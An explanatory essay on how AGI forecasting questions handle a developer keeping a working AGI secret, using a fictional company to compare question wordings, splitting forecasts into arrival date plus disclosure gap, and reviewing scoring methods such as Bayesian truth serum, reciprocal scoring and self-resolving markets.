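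The Metaculus user uganda made the most direct attempt to forecast the disclosure gap. In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known…*, uganda asks how many hours later historians will judge the AGI to have been online before the public learned of it. In November 2024 the median forecast was about 1,200 hours, or 50 days. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to less than 221 hours, about nine days, and a 16.8% chance to more than 10,000 hours, almost 14 months. By October 2025 the median was 1,334 hours, or 56 days, according to the list of similar questions under Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020).

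For the atomic bomb, the answer would have been about 500 hours, because the United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and announced the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. The working weapon was secret only for those three weeks, although the project had been secret for years. The answer for AGI likewise depends on when the system came online, not on how long its developer had worked on it.

Only 65 people had answered the gap question by October 2025, compared with about 1,900 for the question about the announcement of a general system. Few of the 65 can expect to see their score, since historians won't provide the answer until 50 years after the public learns of the AGI. The median is therefore useful as a rough opinion, but it only weakly supports any precise value of the concealment probability, s.

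### One hidden AGI, eleven answers

Suppose a company called Halden builds an AGI in mid-March 2028 and tells nobody outside. In mid-June 2029 a newspaper publishes internal documents about it. Halden immediately confirms that the system exists, gives the true date and lets experts test it, but doesn't put it on sale. The system passes all the tests in both Metaculus questions, and no earlier system has done so.

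The table applies each kind of question to this case. Questions that originally had earlier deadlines have new dates.

| Question | Answer | When the judge could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: when will someone announce a weakly general system? | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| Metaculus: when will someone announce a general system? | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| Will a major lab claim AGI in 2028? | No | End of 2028 |
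| Will a major lab claim AGI in 2029? | Yes, if Halden's confirmation counts as a claim | June 2029 |
| Manifold: will someone create and announce AGI before 2029? | No | 1 January 2029 |
| RAND: will a government declare AGI by the end of 2029? | No, unless an official formally claims Halden's success for the country | End of 2029, or the day of the declaration |
| Forecasting Research Institute: when will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | No date yet | Once the system is on sale and most of the panel agrees |
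| AI Impacts: when will the capability be feasible? | March 2028 or earlier | June 2029, if somebody goes back to check |
| *AI 2027*: when will a company have it internally? | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Manifold: will it be public by the end of 2030 that a lab believed it had AGI before October 2028? | Yes | June 2029 |
| Metaculus: how long before the public knew did AGI come online? | About 11,000 hours | June 2079 |

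On New Year's Day 2029, the answers to questions about announcements and claims were correct as worded. A judge who recorded "no" for a question about whether AGI existed by that day would have been wrong, and could not have found out for more than five months.

If Halden had called the documents forgeries and refused all tests, the judge of the weakly general question would have had neither a demonstration nor a developer's statement. The committee for the general question could still have accepted the documents and answered June 2029, even if it did not vote until 2030.

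### When an announcement date is read as an arrival date

Metaculus dates Halden's AGI 15 months after it arrived. Someone who forecast March 2028 for the announcement would have named the month the technology arrived, but would get a worse score than someone who forecast June 2029.

Forecasters can predict the same announcement date but disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose Ana expects AGI to arrive in October 2030 and its developer to announce it a month later. Ben expects it to arrive in November 2029 and stay secret for a year. Both predict an announcement in November 2030, but their arrival dates are 11 months apart. A government deciding when to have safeguards ready would need to know which of them is right.

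Changes in the predicted announcement date are ambiguous too. If AI companies tightened their security, a forecaster might expect AGI to stay secret for longer and predict an announcement six months later than before. A newspaper could then report that AGI seemed further away, even though the forecaster still expected it to arrive on the same day.

Treating a forecast of AGI's announcement as a forecast of its arrival normally makes AGI seem later than forecasters expect, because an honest announcement can't come before arrival. Other features of a question can make AGI seem earlier, since a developer might make a credible but mistaken claim, or a system might pass Metaculus's tests while failing at much of the cognitive work that people do. The robot requirement could delay the answer, because a company with a secret AGI has little reason to have it build a model Ferrari.

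The choice of tests probably affects the current medians more than secrecy does. The two announcement medians are more than three years apart, while the median forecast of the disclosure gap is less than two months. For most people who want to know what "Metaculus predicts AGI by 2030" means, the tests are therefore more useful to look at first. Someone who expects a state to build AGI secretly has more reason to worry about the gap.

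Differences in wording also make it hard to compare groups of forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. A change within one group is fairly easy to interpret if its question has stayed the same. But Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute can produce different dates even if their forecasters expect the same technical progress, because Metaculus asks about an announcement and the Institute asks about a commercial product.

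### Splitting the forecast in two

Forecasters can keep both the arrival date and the public check if they forecast arrival and the disclosure gap separately:

announcement date = arrival date + disclosure gap

Here "announcement" includes any way the public learns of the system. Suppose Carla gives AGI a 20% chance of first arriving in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, spread evenly over each year, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. If it arrives, she gives a 70% chance that the public will learn of it immediately, a 20% chance after one year, and a 10% chance after two.

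| Year | Chance that AGI first arrives | Chance that the public first learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 14% |
| 2029 | 20% | 18% |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Total by the end of 2030 | 60% | 52% |

The 14% for 2028 is the 20% chance that AGI arrives that year multiplied by the 70% chance that it becomes public the same year. The 18% for 2029 is 14 points for an AGI that arrives and becomes public that year, plus four for one that arrived in 2028 and stayed secret for a year. The figure for 2030 is two points higher because the public could also learn that year of an AGI that arrived in 2028 and stayed secret for two years.

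Carla's median arrival date is around 1 July 2030, but her median announcement date is in late November. Anyone who saw only the announcement forecast would think she expected AGI almost five months later than she does.

The difference between the two totals is the 8% chance of an AGI that is still secret at the end of 2030. Dividing 8 by 60 gives a concealment probability of about 13%. If the public has seen no AGI by then, the chance that one exists is 8/(8 + 40), or about 17%.

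A judge can score her 52% forecast that the public will know of AGI at the end of 2030, just as when she stated s in advance, regardless of what any company is hiding.

If Halden's AGI came out as in the example, a judge could score her three times:

- At the end of 2028, her 14% chance of public knowledge that year would have a Brier score of about 0.02, because the public knew of no AGI.
- After the exposure in June 2029, her 20% chance of arrival in 2028 would score 0.64, because an AGI had in fact arrived.
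- Her 10% chance of a gap longer than a year would score 0.81, because Halden had kept the secret for 15 months.

These scores would show that AGI arrived sooner than she expected and that the company hid it for longer than she expected. A forecast of the announcement date alone would not separate the two mistakes. If nobody ever exposed Halden, the judge could still score her announcement forecast, but would need another way to score her forecasts of the arrival date and the gap.

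Carla should use a whole range of gaps, as she does here, because a median may not reflect a small chance of a very long secret. Even if every forecasted gap is as short as the gap question's published figures from November 2024 allow, the average is about 2,470 hours, or 103 days, twice the 50-day median. With a 10% yearly chance of arrival, that average implies at least a 2.8% chance that an undisclosed AGI exists on any given date, while the median would give only 1.4%.

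The gap also depends on who builds the AGI. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the group that builds the first AGI would be part of a government project, though only 97 people had answered. Carla guessed earlier that a state's AGI had a 60% chance of still being secret at the deadline and a company's had a 10% chance. If she combined those guesses with the Metaculus forecast, her overall s would be 15.5%.

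Question writers could make the gap easier to score by asking what the evidence shows two years after the public learns of an AGI, instead of 50. Governments might still be withholding some records, so the answer would be less certain than a historian's in 2079. But forecasters would get their scores in time to improve their next forecasts.

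## Can forecasts be scored if the answer never becomes public?

Forecasters have tried two ways to score an arrival forecast like Carla's when nobody ever exposes a company like Halden. They can grade forecasts of the visible steps that should come before AGI, or compare forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome.

### Grading the steps on the way

*AI 2027* suits the first approach because it gave numbers for 2025 and 2026, before its fictional AGI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared the 2025 numbers with what happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. Overall, they put the pace at about 65%.

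That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less central than other measures, so they averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Someone who thinks compute drives everything else could defend the higher numbers.

| Indicator | Prediction for 2025 | What the graders found | Main evidence |
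|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Public scores |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Company statements and press reports |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion as of October | Press reports |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A rising curve | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace | METR's tests |
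| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's | Outsiders' estimates |
| Speed-up of AI research | A growing speed-up | Behind the predicted pace | Surveys, one experiment and judgement |

The task-length forecast has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace the forecasters' model implied. A strict judge would use the published graph, because it was the only one readers had.

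Anyone can check the first three rows from public sources. The last two concern events inside companies, and the graders are much less sure of them. The graders say companies reveal so little about training compute that a bigger run is hard to rule out.

"Uplift" is how much faster a company's research goes with AI than without it. In an experiment by METR, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI made their coding twice as fast. The METR result came out after *AI 2027* and led the graders to lower their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. One of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the very low grade for uplift came mostly from this revised view of its level, not its rate of growth. The AI Futures Project told another reader that it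 really wished it had better estimates.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall pace to about 75%, within a range of 70% to 90%. The increase doesn't clearly show that AI sped up, because the graders had dropped the old compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including SWE-bench, one of the worst misses. They also left the computing budget of China's largest AI company ungraded because they had too little data.

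In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The graders counted this as a miss because they "probably would have heard by now". They may well be right, but they would have given the same grade if the merger had happened in secret.

Kokotajlo's simplest model for coding shows how much depends on a number that outsiders can't see. It starts with the speed-up that AI gives a company's programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months. When AI makes coding 20 times as fast, he thinks, the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. If the speed-up today is 2, his own estimate, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If it is 4, as an Anthropic staff survey found in April, the wait is 13 months. If it is 1.2, the top of the range in METR's research, the wait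 is 33 months. (METR thinks its range is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.)

The project also made forecasts from revenue and from task length, and all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but admit they may have unconsciously picked inputs that fit their existing beliefs.

### Why matching the path does not settle the forecast

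Forecasters who agree about benchmark progress can disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But it adds that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect both fast gains and a late arrival. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up.

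Suppose Carla gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and Dev gives 20%, but both had put 70% on the leading company's revenue reaching $18 billion in 2025. It did, so their Brier scores are the same, and the result gives no reason to prefer one AGI forecast over the other. If Carla had said 80% and Dev 40%, her score would have been better. That would show some skill at forecasting AI revenue, which may or may not carry over to AGI.

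Secrecy can also make the indicators misleading when they matter most. If a company built an AGI in 2028 but kept selling its older models, METR's results for released models would level off. A grader would then conclude that progress had fallen behind a forecast of AGI by 2028, even though the forecast had already come true.

Lifland and Kokotajlo don't claim that their grades are conclusive. They expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI would begin to take over its own development in 2027. The pace also gives only a rough date. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI able to replace the leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

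Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that AI company employees could judge fairly easily whether AI had fully automated AI research. If the company didn't release its best system, the public might have to wait to find out.

### Bayesian truth serum

The second approach needs no outcome. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the best-known version, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each panel member gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, these predictions reveal what respondents know about other people's knowledge.

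An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the panel predicted:

information score = ln(share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of two predictions is the square root of their product. For predictions of 10% and 40%, it is 20%, while the ordinary average is 25%.

Suppose a panel of 100 people answers the question "Does a hidden AGI exist?" and 30 say yes. For simplicity, suppose also that every member predicted 20% would say yes and 80% no. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.3/0.2), about 0.41, and each "no" scores ln(0.7/0.8), about −0.13.

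Members also get a prediction score, which is zero if their prediction is perfect and negative otherwise. Here the prediction score is 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about −0.03. If both scores count equally, members who said yes finish with 0.38 and those who said no with −0.16.

The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. Someone who believes the hidden AGI exists will guess that this belief is more common than most of the panel thinks, and so should expect "yes" to score well. A sceptic should expect the same of "no". Prelec proved that honest answers have the best expected score if the panel is large, its members start from the same background beliefs and update them rationally, and everyone else is honest.

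Some evidence suggests that the method works in surveys. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested it in several studies, mainly by asking people which items they recognised. According to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues found that it made people more honest in online surveys. But people know whether they recognise an item, and Weaver and Prelec describe the method as a tool for private matters such as opinions, tastes and behaviour. A panel member can honestly report an opinion about a hidden AGI without knowing whether one exists.

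In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed using the same two questions to find the right answer, by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. In the example that answer is "yes", although 70 of the 100 people said no. This would be an impressive result if the 30 who said yes were engineers who had used the system and knew that the others hadn't. If they had only read the same rumour on a forum, the scores would be identical, because the formula uses only the panel's answers and predictions.

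### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues' own method is simpler. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* put it, if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

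Forecasters who are scored on how closely they agree could win without doing any research. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all say zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, if the prize is worth the effort, and if they all expect careful research to lead to the same number.

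In the first of two studies, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten short-term outcomes, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group.

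In the second study, in summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies. Nobody could observe most of these outcomes, because the government would not adopt most of the policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020. Of the 19 forecasters who later completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

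The organisers could check the forecasts of total deaths without any new policy. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Both medians were far too low, even though the forecasters had good records, strong incentives and plenty of public data.

### Markets that settle themselves

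Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters see one another's answers. The market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, combines them with any private information, and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
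3. The final forecast stands in for the truth. The market pays earlier forecasters for how much they moved the previous forecast towards it, and charges them if they moved it away.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they would otherwise have too much influence over their own reward.

If a forecaster raises the forecast from 20% to 40% and the market closes at 60%, the payment is 0.6 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.30. If it closes at 10%, the forecaster loses 0.19.

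The last forecaster can stand in for the truth only if they know more than the earlier ones did. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and share the same starting beliefs. They also assume that different private information leads to different forecasts, that one person's information is independent of another's given the true answer, and that everyone has at least some minimum amount of relevant information.

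The proof is theoretical, and the paper reports that the few tests of similar methods have given mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and 75% of the market's predictions turned out to be correct. This is weak evidence that markets can work when they pay out on their own prices, because the traders had expected the replication results to decide their winnings. The survey warns that an ordinary market designed to pay out this way would be a bubble, with nothing to support the price.

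### If nobody on the panel knows

All of these methods collect information that the forecasters already have. Secrecy violates the last assumption of the self-resolving market, because most people would see the same things whether or not a hidden AGI existed.

Srinivasan and colleagues write δ (delta) for the minimum difference between what a forecaster would tend to see if the answer were yes and if it were no. They prove a limit on how much an earlier forecaster can distort the final forecast. The limit is proportional to (1 − δ)^k, where k is the number of independent sources of information that the final forecaster has and the earlier one lacks. If δ is 0.05 and k is 100, this factor is 0.6%. If δ is zero, the factor stays at 100% however large k is.

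Karger and colleagues admit that their method, which scores forecasters against the other team's median, discourages people from using information that the other team lacks. Suppose an engineer has used a secret AGI and expects the other team's median to be 5%. The engineer scores best by also saying 5%, while an honest answer of 99% would have a squared error of about 0.88. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as the remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that the whole team misses it. But if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of knowing about a secret AGI, there is a 95% chance that nobody on the team does.

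The engineer might do better in a self-resolving market, where later forecasters could see the 99% forecast and infer that someone had inside knowledge. But they might instead take it for a prank or another Jimmy Apples and move the forecast back to 5%, leaving the engineer with a loss.

The methods are more promising when many people hold small clues. A chip dealer may have noticed an odd order, a recruiter may have lost several candidates to an employer nobody would name, and a utility engineer may know about a new power line. None of them could prove much alone, but a market could combine what they know. The organiser would have to find such people, and would sometimes pay them to break a promise to an employer.

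A panel of well-informed outsiders might still produce a sensible estimate of s, the concealment probability. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk (2022)* recommends supplementing accuracy scores with scores for how well forecasters predict one another's forecasts. If two teams both say there is a 3% chance that a hidden AGI exists, a government learns what careful people think. It should not treat their agreement as evidence that they are right, because they have probably read the same articles.

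### Scoring again after disclosure

The remaining possibility is to wait, and to rescore everyone if a hidden AGI comes to light. To do this fairly, someone has to keep:

- the question and its definition of AGI, exactly as forecasters saw them
- every forecast with its date, including the forecast of the disclosure gap
- the evidence behind the first verdict
- a rule, written in advance, for what would change that verdict.

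Existing scorecards follow some of these practices. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) promises never to edit a prediction after publication or quietly revise a verdict, and it gives a reason for each grade. It graded its ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Because it grades itself, it tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in an essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It records in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. This rule would be the most useful of them if AGI were secret.

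The developer's records matter even more. If Halden kept dated test results and a working copy of the 2028 model, experts could test the model years later against the definition forecasters had used. If Halden kept only the results, experts would have to trust its tests. If it deleted everything, they would have only employees' memories. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its results, a short code that reveals nothing about a file but matches only that file. When the developer released the file, anyone could confirm that the file had not changed since the hash appeared, but not that the developer had reported its results honestly.

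Delaying a reward makes it a weaker incentive. At 5% annual interest, a $100 prize paid in 25 years is worth about $30 today, and the forecaster may have retired or died by then. Reputation may last longer than money, but few people will work hard on a forecast for the benefit of future historians.

If forecasters get their prizes only after a disclosure, they will all say 100%, because a company that never built an AGI has nothing to disclose. The organiser therefore needs to set a deadline, when the official answer becomes "no" if no AGI has been disclosed.

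Scoring forecasts at a later date brings the report with the best expected score closer to the forecaster's honest estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will exist by the deadline and a 50% chance that, if it does, it will still be secret then. Suppose also that the chance of continued secrecy halves every year. If forecasts are scored at the deadline, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 25%. The best report rises to 37.5% if scoring happens one year later, and to about 47% if it happens three years later. A $100 prize paid in three years is worth about $86 today, so waiting a few years costs little and removes most of the distortion.

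If the secret lasted longer, somebody would have to reopen the question without a prize. Forecasters who gave AGI a high probability and seemed wrong at the deadline would have the strongest motive to do so, while those who scored well would have good reason to leave the old scores alone. A neutral organisation could review every closed question on a fixed schedule, but it would have to outlast the secret. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography hidden for more than four times as long as Metaculus's two AGI questions have been open.
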